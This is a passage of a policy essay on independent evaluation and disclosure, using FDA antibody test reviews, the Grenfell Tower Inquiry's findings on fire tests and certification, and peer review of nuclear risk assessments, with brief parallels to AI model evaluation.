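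The evaluators measured sensitivity, the share of samples with antibodies that a test detects, and specificity, the share of samples without antibodies that it reports as negative. The May statement mentioned recommended thresholds for both without giving numbers. The results suggest the thresholds were 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, because every kit that the FDA lists as authorised reached both figures on at least one panel. Makers withdrew some kits that had also reached both figures on at least one panel.

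The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that by early 2021 the FDA had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the authorisation requests for antibody tests that the cancer institute had evaluated. The evaluated kits were not chosen at random, so that proportion may not hold for all the tests on sale.

The FDA published thorough results, but late. The laboratory ran its first kits on 21 April, but the FDA posted nothing until 4 June, and then only for tests on which it had already made a decision, according to a CDC (2020) advisory to laboratories. For those six weeks, buyers had to rely on the makers' figures or do their own checks. The published results covered failures as well as successes, including kits not yet sold in the United States. The report on a kit could include the result for every sample, as the FDA's report on a Jiangsu Superbio kit did.

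### Why small errors matter

Even an antibody test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity can be wrong in about half of its positive results when few people have been infected. Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 5% of them have had the virus. Of the 500 who were infected, 450 test positive. Of the 9,500 who were not, 5%, or 475, also test positive. Only 450 of the 925 positive results, or 49%, are correct.

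That share is called the positive predictive value. If $p$ is the proportion of people previously infected, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

The share of positive results that are correct depends heavily on $p$, the share of people who have had the virus. Where $p$ is 20%, about 82% of the test's positive results are correct, and where it is 1%, about 15% are. Negative results are much more reliable, with more than 99% correct when $p$ is 5%. So most of the people the test misleads are told that they have antibodies, and they may conclude that they are immune.

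Shah and Shuren gave the same warning and suggested that some people might need two tests. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, about 94% of people who test positive on both have the antibodies. That percentage would be lower if both kits reacted to the same irrelevant antibody.

The errors also damage the research that the March policy was meant to speed up. A survey using this test would find 9.25% of people positive when the true figure is 5%. Statisticians can correct this error only if they know the test's specificity.

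### How named kits performed

The FDA's table gives the independent results but not the makers' own accuracy figures, so a reader cannot compare the two directly. But each company in the table below had made some claim for its product, and the panel tested those claims.

| Kit | Samples with antibodies detected | Samples without antibodies reported negative | PPV at 5% prevalence (95% interval) | Status |
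|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Architect | 27 of 30 | 80 of 80 | 100% (46–100%) | Authorised |
| Cellex qSARS-CoV-2 | 23 of 30 | 80 of 80 | 100% (40–100%) | Withdrawn by maker |
| Chembio DPP | 23 of 28 | 65 of 80 | 19% (11–29%) | Authorisation revoked |
| RayBiotech | 21 of 30 | 46 of 80 | 8% (5–12%) | Removed from list |

RayBiotech's kit had been on the list of notified tests, which was open only to tests their makers had validated. On the panel, it gave false positives on 34 of the 80 samples without antibodies. If 5% of people had been infected, a positive result would raise the chance that a given person had been infected only from 5% to 8%.

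Cellex sold an "IgG/IgM" test, named after two types of antibody. All 30 positive samples contained both types, and the kit detected IgM in two of them. Its overall score came entirely from its IgG results.

Chembio's case suggests that ordinary review might not have solved the problem. The FDA had authorised this kit, so reviewers had accepted the evidence for it, yet its specificity on the panel was 81%. Reviewers who read a company's data can find a badly designed study, but they may be unable to tell that the kit will do worse on somebody else's samples.

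### What 110 samples can settle

Even the Abbott kit, which gave no false positives on 80 negative samples, could be wrong about more than half of its positives. As with the clean trials in the first section, a perfect record only puts an upper limit on the error rate. The 95% interval for the kit's specificity runs from 95.4% to 100%, and its PPV interval starts at 46%.

A kit that correctly identifies 27 of 30 positive samples and 76 of 80 negative samples scores exactly 90% on sensitivity and 95% on specificity. Its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 74% and 97%, and its true specificity between 88% and 98%. At 5% prevalence, the low ends of both ranges give a positive predictive value (PPV) of 24%, and the high ends give 72%. Estimating a specificity near 95% to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 negative samples. These ranges account only for chance, and FDA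 warns that the samples were not randomly selected and that results on serum and plasma may not hold for finger-prick blood.

The panel was therefore good at exposing terrible kits but often could not tell adequate ones from slightly inadequate ones. If a kit must detect at least 27 of 30 positive samples to pass, one with a true sensitivity of 90% fails about 35% of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 85% passes about 32% of the time. If the weaker kit gets a second attempt on fresh samples, its chance of passing at least once rises to 54%.

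Five authorised kits, from Advaite, Bio-Rad, Euroimmun, Jiangsu Well and United Biomedical, missed 90% sensitivity or 95% specificity on their first panel but reached both on a second, using the same production lot. When the two runs were pooled, four of the five were still just under one of the thresholds. Retesting was reasonable given such a small panel, and the FDA published both runs and the pooled figures, so anyone can see how close the results were to the thresholds. If a company had published only the second run, its kit would have looked like a clear pass.

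### Would prior review have cost useful tests?

For tests that diagnose a current infection, the case for speed is strong. A patient who can't be tested may infect others, and GAO found that letting laboratories use unauthorised tests did increase the supply early on. But when the FDA reviewed 125 requests from laboratories that had developed their own diagnostic tests, it found design or validation problems in 82 and helped many of the developers correct them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021). From 16 March, commercial makers of diagnostic tests could also sell first and apply afterwards, but relatively few did. One that did found that insurers would not pay for an unauthorised test.

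The argument is weaker for antibody tests because their main legitimate use was research, and researchers need a test of known accuracy more than they need 164 tests to choose from.

The laboratory began its independent testing of the kits 36 days after the March policy, and most entries in the FDA's table give a single day for the laboratory work. Much of the difficulty was in finding samples. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 test developers who had tried to get validation material said that getting it was challenging or somewhat challenging. Shuren and Stenzel concluded that the government should set up its own evaluation capacity before the next outbreak. RAPS reported that they expected this to bring accurate tests to market sooner, since makers would no longer have to find samples themselves.

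That capacity did not exist in March 2020, and the FDA could not have retested every kit that spring. By 4 May the cancer institute had delivered data on just 13 kits. But the FDA could have authorised a few good kits for surveys and kept the rest, including kits like RayBiotech's, off the market until they had been tested. This would have delayed researchers by some weeks.

The FDA was also slow to end its exceptions. By September 2021 it had authorised more than 400 COVID-19 tests and sample-collection devices, but another 370 tests could still be used while they awaited review. It began to phase out that arrangement only in November. GAO recommended that the agency write down, before another emergency, the conditions under which it would start and stop allowing unreviewed tests.

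## Fire tests and certificates for the materials used at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread over the outside walls and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in plastic-cored panels, with combustible foam boards behind them. Outside laboratories had tested these building products and outside bodies had certified them, unlike the antibody kits of March 2020, which went on sale based only on their makers' claims.

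A public inquiry chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024. In the summary, quoted in Specification Online's *Governments, construction industry and fire service all to blame for Grenfell disaster* (2024), the inquiry named "systematic dishonesty" by the makers as one very significant reason for the combustible cladding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of that report, traces how the dishonesty got past the laboratories and certifiers. A public inquiry cannot rule on criminal or civil liability. Claude Wehrle, a central witness from Arconic, which made the cladding panels, declined to give oral evidence, citing French law, so the findings about him rest on his emails and written statement.

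### What the fire tests measure

Small-scale fire tests expose a sample of one product to a flame and measure how easily it ignites, how fast flame spreads across it, and how much heat and smoke it gives off. In Britain, two such tests together could earn a product a Class 0 rating. The main European test, the single burning item test, helps place products in classes that run from A1 (best) to F. The laboratory has to test the product in the form builders will use.

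The European procedure lets a laboratory discount an outlier. The laboratory burns at least three specimens and grades the mean. If the mean misses the target, the laboratory may burn two more, discard the highest and lowest of the five results and grade the mean of the remaining three. For example, if the limit is 120 and the first three specimens score 100, 100 and 250, their mean of 150 is a fail. Two further scores of 100 and 110 would turn it into a pass, because the laboratory would discard the 250.

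In the large-scale British test, BS 8414, the laboratory builds a section of external wall on a tall rig, complete with insulation, cavity and cladding, lights a fire at the bottom and records temperatures higher up. The pass criteria are in a separate document, BR 135. One is that the upper sensors must not record more than 600°C within a set time. A pass applies only to the combination of materials tested, since the same insulation may burn differently behind other cladding. Part 1 of the standard covers walls with a masonry backing, and part 2 covers walls on a steel frame.

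Government guidance advised that insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall should be of "limited combustibility", a standard that plastic foams cannot meet. The alternative was to use a wall system that had passed the BS 8414 fire test. A foam maker could therefore truthfully say that particular wall systems containing its boards had passed, but not that the boards were suitable for tall buildings in general.

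### From test report to certificate

Most designers relied on certificates instead of reading test reports. The certificates came mainly from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, and Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the membership body for councils' building inspectors. A manufacturer commissioned tests from a laboratory, received the report, and hired the BBA to assess the product. LABC intended councils to accept its certificates without checking the product again.

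The BBA had strong powers under its contracts. Manufacturers had to disclose all their test data and report anything new at once, and the BBA could suspend or withdraw a certificate if they did not. It also reviewed each certificate every three years. But the manufacturers were also its customers. Arconic negotiated a lower price before it signed, and a senior BBA witness told the Inquiry that it was for the client to decide exactly what the BBA would assess.

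### Arconic's panels

Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panel was a 3-millimetre sheet of polyethylene between two half-millimetre sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet it flat or, as they did at Grenfell Tower, hang it on concealed rails after a fabricator had folded it into a shallow tray called a cassette.

The French test house CSTB tested the riveted and cassette forms of the panel in December 2004. The riveted panel achieved Class B. CSTB had to stop the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Folding a panel into a cassette means cutting through the aluminium, which exposes more of the plastic core, and molten polyethylene can collect in the cassette's ledges.

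Wehrle said in his statement that colleagues had treated the cassette result as an anomaly. They had burned only one specimen and could have checked the result by burning more, but Arconic did not test a cassette again until 2011. Meanwhile, it told customers that the panel was Class B in both riveted and cassette forms. The riveted pass was also doubtful, because Wehrle wrote in a 2016 email that Arconic had got it by "arranging" the system to pass, though the Inquiry could not establish how.

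In February 2007 Arconic applied for a BBA certificate on a form that asked for all relevant data from the previous three years. Both CSTB tests fell within that period, but the only fire tests Arconic listed were on a fire-retardant version of the panel. When the BBA asked in May 2007 for data on the standard version, Wehrle sent the riveted result and called it "the fire reaction certificate". The BBA also wrote to CSTB that month, and CSTB agreed to report any major quality failures it found at Arconic's factory, but the BBA never asked CSTB for its fire test results.

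The BBA issued the certificate in January 2008. It covered riveted and cassette panels without distinguishing between them, and according to its front page the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". That statement was based on British tests of the fire-retardant version. The BBA meant the certificate to cover only three colours and finishes, which included neither of the colours chosen for Grenfell Tower.

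Concealment was only partly to blame. CSTB had written in its classification report that Class B applied only to the riveted form, but the BBA overlooked this restriction.

The panel did worse in later tests. CSTB stopped the cassette test early again in 2011 and in 2013, and classed the cassettes as E. The riveted form fell to C in 2013. In January 2014 Arconic had all forms of the panel classed as E. Wehrle told the sales staff to stop using the old classification, but nobody told the BBA. In April an Arconic saleswoman sent the 2008 certificate, without comment, to Harley, which was to install the cladding at Grenfell Tower.

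The BBA was reviewing that certificate at the time. By January 2015 it had written to Arconic at least twelve times without getting the information it needed. It then completed the review using Arconic's website, data sheets and brochures. BBA staff recalled a backlog of reviews. At that time the BBA did not suspend certificates when a manufacturer failed to reply.

Arconic argued that designers were responsible for checking that a panel suited their building, and that the certificate stated only that the panel could reach Class B in some configurations. It also said that a Class B result from 2011 was still valid when it sold the panels for Grenfell Tower. The Inquiry answered that designers cannot consider test results the manufacturer withholds, and that the 2011 result was for riveted panels. Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, accepted that the certificate would mislead a reader.

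### Kingspan's insulation

Kingspan's K15, a phenolic foam board, made up about 5% of the insulation on the tower, but its history matters mainly because Kingspan created a market for combustible foam on tall buildings. The Inquiry describes eight BS 8414 tests of walls containing K15 between May 2005 and July 2014.

| Date | Version of K15 in the wall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Old formulation, soon replaced | Pass |
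| December 2007 to June 2008 (four tests) | New formulation, then on sale | Four fails |
| January 2014 | Not established | Fail |
| March 2014 | Trial version | Fail |
| July 2014 | A different trial version | Pass |

Neither passing test used the board that customers could buy for most of those years. A wall containing the new formulation first received a BR 135 classification in June 2015.

For the 2005 test, Kingspan covered its K15 insulation with a non-combustible cement-based board that nobody would use as cladding. It hoped that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, would then endorse using K15 behind any non-combustible cladding. BRE wrote no report endorsing this, but Kingspan still told customers that K15 itself had passed and was suitable for use above 18 metres.

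By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a different board. The foam contained a different mixture of gases, and the foil on each face now had small holes. The foil's manufacturer had warned Kingspan that the holes could let gases from the burning foam escape and catch fire. After the wall test of December 2007, Ivor Meredith, the employee who organised Kingspan's fire tests, described the result to his managers as a "raging inferno". In small indicative tests in 2008, the new board ignited faster than the old one and gave off about twice as much heat.

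Meredith also recorded two sets of comments from BRE. The official comments were that the wall as a whole had failed and that BRE could not attribute the failure to any one component. The unofficial comments were that the foam had kept burning after the flame source was out, and that BRE staff did not remember the product doing that in 2005. BRE's witnesses denied giving comments in that way. The Inquiry believed Meredith, partly because of an email in which he asked BRE to confirm that it would keep to the official version in writing.

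The BBA certified K15 in October 2008. The small-scale fire data it held came from tests between 1991 and 2003, and none of those tests used the board then on sale. Kingspan did not mention that the 2005 test was on an obsolete version, or that four walls had failed in later tests. Kingspan suggested wording that described "the product" as meeting BR 135, and the BBA used it in the certificate. The certificate also advised anyone working on a building over 18 metres to consult Kingspan.

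Two months later the BBA proposed adding to the certificate that the test covered one specific construction on masonry walls. Philip Heath, Kingspan's technical manager, wrote, "Let the file gather dust, guys." Two BBA witnesses thought the amended certificate did not come out until July 2013.

LABC's certificate followed in May 2009. LABC gave the assessment to Herefordshire council, which was close to Kingspan's factory and had no buildings over 18 metres in its area. The surveyor, David Jones, had no training in fire testing and told LABC so. He said LABC told him he could rely on the BBA certificate. LABC disputed this, but the Inquiry accepted his account. His only documents were that certificate and a Kingspan brochure. He wrongly concluded that K15 could "be considered as a material of limited combustibility".

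The two documents agreed because Kingspan had supplied the wording for both, so LABC's review added almost nothing to the BBA's. If two reviewers each have an even chance of spotting an error and look separately, at least one will spot it 75% of the time, but this falls to 50% if the second only reads the first one's verdict. The certificate also gave Kingspan one less reason to test. Heath told colleagues that the company would do no more large-scale fire testing and would rely on the certificate "until we are challenged".

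A director of Rockwool, a rival insulation maker, complained to LABC in 2009, but LABC's technical director dismissed it as a competitor's gripe. Wintech, a façade consultancy, had been asking since 2006 how one test on masonry could justify using K15 on steel frames. In October 2013 it threatened to make its concerns public unless Kingspan produced steel-frame test data within six months.

Kingspan resumed large-scale testing in January 2014. When the wall tested in March failed, Kingspan complained formally to BRE and warned that it was consulting lawyers. BRE did not give in, which shows that a laboratory can refuse a paying customer. But BRE did issue a test report, which became the basis for many "desktop assessments" supporting the use of K15 on other walls. These assessments are written opinions that an untested wall would pass.

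The July wall passed its test, but it was built with a trial board that Kingspan never sold. There was evidence that Meredith had made sure the "trial" labels came off before the boards reached BRE. BRE described them in its report only as "K15 Kooltherm insulation board". Kingspan used the result to sell standard K15 until October 2020.

Kingspan's managers told the Inquiry that any component might have caused the failures of 2007 and 2008, and that those results were not relevant to the BBA certificate. The first point is partly fair, because BS 8414 tests whole walls. But Kingspan credited K15 with the 2005 pass while refusing to blame it at all for the failures. Its technical director said the company had relied on old tests by mistake. Meredith admitted that Kingspan had tried to get claims into the BBA certificate whether or not they were true. The Independent reports that Kingspan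 has long said K15 was used on the tower without its knowledge, and the Inquiry agreed that the company learned of this only after the fire.

### Celotex's insulation

Most of the insulation on the tower was RS5000, a polyisocyanurate foam made by Celotex. Celotex could not understand how Kingspan had produced a foam board that seemed to satisfy the guidance for tall buildings. It then set out to enter the same market through what the Inquiry, as quoted by Inside Housing, called a "dishonest scheme".

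Celotex advertised RS5000 as having passed BS 8414 and therefore as acceptable above 18 metres. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* explains that Celotex mentioned only in the small print that the test covered a whole wall. A careful reader could have found that limit. The more serious problem was that the test itself "had been manipulated", in the Inquiry's words, and readers could not have found this out because Celotex did not disclose it.

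The panel thought that BRE had been more helpful to its customer over K15 than BRE's witnesses admitted. It found BRE complicit in the deception over RS5000, saying that the organisation had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests". LABC also certified RS5000. According to The Independent, Celotex says it has since reviewed and improved its process controls, quality management and marketing.

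### What outsiders could check

| Body | Its customer | What it saw | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTB | Arconic | The panel's results in both forms | Summaries, after asking Arconic |
| BRE | Kingspan, Celotex | The walls it burned, including those that failed | Whatever report the maker chose to show |
| BBA | Arconic, Kingspan | The test data the maker sent | The certificate |
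| LABC | Kingspan, Celotex | For K15, the BBA certificate and a brochure | The certificate |

Wintech and Rockwool could tell that the claims for K15 were too broad, because anyone who knew BS 8414 knew that it did not approve individual products. But they could not tell that Kingspan had stopped selling the board BRE burned in the 2005 test, because the new board had the same name. To find out, they would have needed to compare the report on the tested board, which Kingspan was reluctant to show anyone, with Kingspan's internal records of what the factory was now making.

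The American laboratory that tested antibody kits reduced this problem by recording production lots. A fire laboratory could go further by buying boards from a builders' merchant and keeping a sample of what it burned. AI developers can create the same problem without dishonesty if they test an early version of a model and then train it further before release. An outside evaluator can record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, but somebody still has to check that the same weights, with the same safeguards, were deployed.

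Arconic's results were eventually easier to find. It told the Inquiry that CSTB had published all of them on its website, but CSTB published only summaries, and the Inquiry could trace the European classifications there only as far back as 5 December 2014. Arconic confirmed the order for the Grenfell panels on 18 March 2015. In the three months between those dates, a British designer could have learned that the cassettes were Class E, but only by checking the British certificate against a French laboratory's website. The BBA also missed the classification, although it was relying on public information to finish its review in January.

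In August 2017, after the fire, the BBA reissued the certificate, still with the wrong Class B rating. In February 2018 a BBC journalist sent it reports from 2013 to 2015 that gave the panel's true classifications. The BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test that November, from an expert's report to the Inquiry, and then suspended the certificate.

### What the Inquiry recommended and what the government has done

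The Inquiry proposed that a new construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself. Each certificate would include copies of all the supporting test results. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history, and the law would also require them to supply, on request, all test results that support their claims about fire performance.

The government accepted 49 of the Inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle, according to a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe, *The Government’s Annual Report 2026*. The proposals on certificates and test results are among the nine. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists both as still "in progress". Ministers published a white paper on construction products in February 2026, and consultation on it closed in May. They plan to respond later in the year and to introduce a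 general safety requirement for products "when Parliamentary time allows". The government counted 30 of 61 recommendations on all subjects, including earlier ones, as complete, but only 9 of the 28 on the construction industry.

Ministers have refused to let the regulator certify products, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a dangerous panel might be slow to condemn it. The white paper instead proposes licences for testing and certification bodies, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Annual report on Grenfell Tower Inquiry published*. Manufacturers could still pay the bodies that certify their products, so much would depend on how strictly the regulator policed the licences. Some AI evaluators are likewise paid by the developers whose systems they assess. The UK Accreditation Service already oversaw certifiers such as the BBA, but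 the Inquiry found that it "failed to apply proper standards of monitoring and supervision", as quoted in City AM's *Grenfell Tower fire*.

The government has committed to less disclosure of test results than the Inquiry asked for. Designers would get free access to the results that a manufacturer relied on to sell its product, and the regulator could demand the rest. Designers would not automatically see results like Kingspan's four failures of 2007 and 2008 or Arconic's cassette test, because the companies did not rely on them. The power to demand results helps only if the regulator knows or suspects that they exist. The Inquiry's proposal that manufacturers hand over every result is stronger, but Arconic ignored a similar duty in its contract with the BBA. If laboratories had to send every result, pass or fail, straight to the regulator, disclosure would depend less on the manufacturer's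 honesty.

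## How nuclear risk assessment came to require peer review

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, which estimated how often a reactor core might melt and how much harm would follow. The study was nearly a foot thick, and specialists struggled to follow it. Officials used its short summary to argue that reactors were safe. In January 1979, after outside experts had examined the study, the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and said that the original peer review had been inadequate.

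Owners of American nuclear plants now have other engineers review their risk models against a technical standard and record the faults. This system took about 25 more years to build.

### From a broken pipe to an accident frequency

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in 1972. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. According to an official NRC history, some AEC officials also hoped to prove that reactors were safe. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day. The study took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The NRC inherited the study in January 1975, when the agency replaced the AEC as regulator.

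The team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents, because no commercial reactor of the kind it studied had ever melted its core. By 1978 the largest US reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. Under the formula for clean trials in the first section, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a melt rate as high as one in 100 per reactor per year. Any lower figure has to come from a model of how accidents happen, as it does in many safety cases for AI.

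The team used two kinds of diagram. The first, an event tree, starts with a fault, such as a large cooling pipe breaking, and follows what could happen next. At each branch, a safety system either works or fails. In the study's simplified example, four systems matter after the break: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity, and containment. Four branches give 16 sequences, but about half can be dropped because none of the other systems work without power. To get the frequency of a sequence, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the probability of each later failure.

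A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to its possible causes. The analyst adds the probabilities of two faults if either would cause the failure, and multiplies them if both have to happen together. For example, loss of alternating current and loss of direct current would each disable the safety systems, so if each has a probability of 0.001, the total is about 0.002.

Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that either of two pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the frequency of a melt is

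$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\ \text{per year.}$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a technician who leaves the same valve shut on each. Both pumps then fail together about 1.08 times in 1,000, and the frequency of a melt rises about elevenfold, to roughly one in 930,000 per year. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The study devoted considerable effort to such failures, but they are hard to quantify, and the estimated frequency of a melt is very sensitive to them.

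The Reactor Safety Study added up the probabilities of the accident sequences that ended in a molten core and estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant one meltdown every 200 years on average.

### What the summary left out

The executive summary compared reactor accidents with more familiar dangers. It put the chance of an accident at any of 100 plants killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. It estimated that a person living near a reactor had one chance in five billion per year of dying in a reactor accident. The summary disclaimed any judgement on whether such risks were acceptable. The NRC's chairman was less cautious in the press release, calling the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

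The charts in the summary counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained this and said that comparable data on delayed harm did not exist for other hazards. But the omission was large. By the summary's own figures, an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly, because accidents that killed ten or more had a chance of only one in three million. It would also cause about 170 extra cancers a year, with cases continuing for a few decades. Even if that rate fell steadily to zero over 30 years, the total would be about 2,500.

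### The Lewis report

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear energy, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the commission set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. One member, Robert Budnitz, took a senior post at the NRC in August 1978, a month before the group reported, so the group was not fully independent. Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group, and its blunt report supports his claim.

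In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues found the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In a footnote, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. In the figures above, that limit is one in 100, and only the model supports the lower figure of one in 20,000.

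The whole group agreed that the study "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The summary's charts showed the probabilities as uncertain by a factor of five either way. The group could not say how much wider the range should be, or even whether the estimates were too high or too low. Thin data, weak statistics and poor treatment of failures with a common cause could have made the risk look smaller than it was. The risk could also have looked larger than it was, because the study made little allowance for operators improvising in an emergency and often used the pessimistic assumptions customary in regulation. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

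The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, had published its own reviews of the Reactor Safety Study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* finds that the two generally agree, except on one type of accident and on whether the study's figures were too pessimistic or too optimistic. It argues that the figures were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

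Some of the faults were plain mistakes. The study's earthquake analysis left out a factor for the number of pairs of safety systems that could fail together, and used an incorrect formula for the chance of a joint failure. The Lewis group was not convinced by the study's conclusion that earthquakes added little to the risk, and it had similar doubts about fires and about accidents that people start.

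Reviewers had difficulty finding such things because the report had no index, and tracing one calculation meant going from the main text to an appendix and then to another appendix. Lewis and colleagues called this lack of "scrutability" a major failing, because other engineers could trust the results only if they could follow how the team had reached them. Although everything had been published, the evidence was still not transparent.

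### What happened to the outside comments

The AEC had circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters. The final version included an appendix of responses, and the NRC said in a press release that its staff had carefully considered all 1,800 pages of comments. But according to the Lewis group, the time between the draft and the final version was short for so large a study, few organisations had the resources to examine it, and many of the people with the skill to do so worked for the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions".

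The staff also evaded good criticism. Reviewers repeatedly asked them to label the deaths in the summary's charts "early fatalities", but they did not. One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version. The group quoted this count without endorsing it.

Two of the staff's replies to critics were worse than no reply. To defend fault trees, the staff printed a chart of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the observed one. They did not mention that the successful predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, where the failure rate of one known component determines the answer. To reassure critics about groundwater, they stated that even a fairly small river would dilute leaked strontium-90 to well below the legal limit. The Lewis group repeated the calculation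 with the study's own numbers and found that a leak of 100 curies a day into a river carrying 13,000 cubic feet a second would produce about three billionths of a curie per litre, ten times the limit.

Some of the critics also lacked rigour. The group complained that in reactor safety a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Serious comments got lost among the rest, and some of the NRC's staff had drifted towards a "siege mentality". The group recommended separating technical review from argument about whether nuclear power was acceptable, allowing enough time for review, and giving responsible reviewers the supporting documents.

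The group also praised the study, calling it a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. The study's team had identified a check valve as the main contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had already dealt with the problem. The team had also shown that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. The group thought the NRC had been slow to act on this.

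### The commission's statement of January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission accepted the group's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also agreed that "the peer review process followed in publishing WASH-1400 was inadequate" and called proper peer review fundamental to sound technical decisions.

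The orders to staff went further than most retractions. The NRC had to send the Lewis report and the statement to everyone known to have received the study, and include both with any further copies. Staff also had to identify past licensing decisions that had relied on the study's estimates. They could still use its methods to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, if they took the criticisms into account.

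Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study might have led the NRC to expect this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. The accident is less useful for judging the study's estimate of how often reactors would melt. If US reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, that estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one melt, and the upper end of its stated range implied about 12%. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 NRC study of 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 found 169 events that could have led to severe core damage. Such near misses are a better test of a risk model than a single accident.

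### A standard, a review team and a list of findings

The NRC's next big risk study, NUREG-1150, got a more formal review. In June 1989, under the law that governs federal advisory committees, the NRC appointed a committee of American and foreign experts to examine it. Routine review of the models for individual plants came later. In 1995 the NRC encouraged the use of probabilistic risk assessment, the modern name for the study's method, in all its regulatory work, which meant relying on models that the plants' owners had built.

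The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for probabilistic risk assessment models in 2002. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to endorse it, along with an industry guide to peer review, in *Regulatory guides; issuance, availability, and withdrawal*. The NRC issued its guide for trial use in February 2004. The current version for conventional reactors, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), is voluntary and combines the standard, the peer review and the NRC's own position.

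Reactor owners' groups and other industry bodies organise the reviews. Qualified engineers who did not build the model compare it with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. The owner can then rely on the reviewed model when asking the NRC to change its licence, for example to allow a longer interval between tests. Under the guide, NRC staff need not review the basic model in depth and can concentrate on its key assumptions and the problems that the peer reviewers raised.

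For years there was no clear rule for deciding when an owner had fixed a problem found in peer review. A working draft by NRC staff and industry representatives (NRC, 2014) describes how owners reported old findings again with every application, because the only accepted way to close a finding was another peer review. Some owners responded in writing only that they disagreed with the reviewers. The draft compared four ways to close a finding and a combination of them, which the industry preferred.

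| Who decides that the fault is fixed | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The original reviewers | They know the problem best | They may no longer be available |
| A new review team | It is independent and uses the latest standard | It takes scarce people away from other reviews |
| NRC staff | Few questions remain for later applications | It takes the most time |
| The plant's owner | It costs little extra | The owner judges its own repair |

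Industry representatives argued that an uninvolved employee of the same company could independently review corrections to a plant's risk model. NRC staff doubted this because companies with several plants use the same methods at each, so an employee who rejected a correction might also be finding fault with the model of his own plant. The industry later wrote a close-out procedure in which an independent team assesses each correction. Its current review guide, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, draws on that procedure.

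The 2020 guide also gave peer reviewers more authority. For one type of application, owners had needed the NRC's approval before using a method outside agreed limits, according to slides by the agency's staff (NRC, 2020). Greg Bowman, an NRC official, told the agency's advisory committee that the new guide would let owners adopt newly developed methods through peer review.

### What the public can read

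Anyone can read WASH-1400, the staff's answers to its critics and the Lewis report, but the public sees less of the reviews done today. The NRC publishes its guides and most licence applications, while the plants' owners keep the risk models and the full peer review reports, which NRC staff can audit. The applications typically only summarise the findings and the owner's answers. According to the NRC draft, even the agency's staff could find these summaries not detailed enough to judge whether a repair was adequate. Some owners supplied the full text of each finding, which the staff preferred.

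An outsider can therefore usually learn that a review took place and read the owner's account of what it found. That is more than the BBA's certificates disclosed about fire tests, but the account still comes from the party under review. There are security reasons to withhold details of how to disable a power station, but they do not obviously apply to a finding that a pump's failure rate was based on too little data.

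### Benefits and costs

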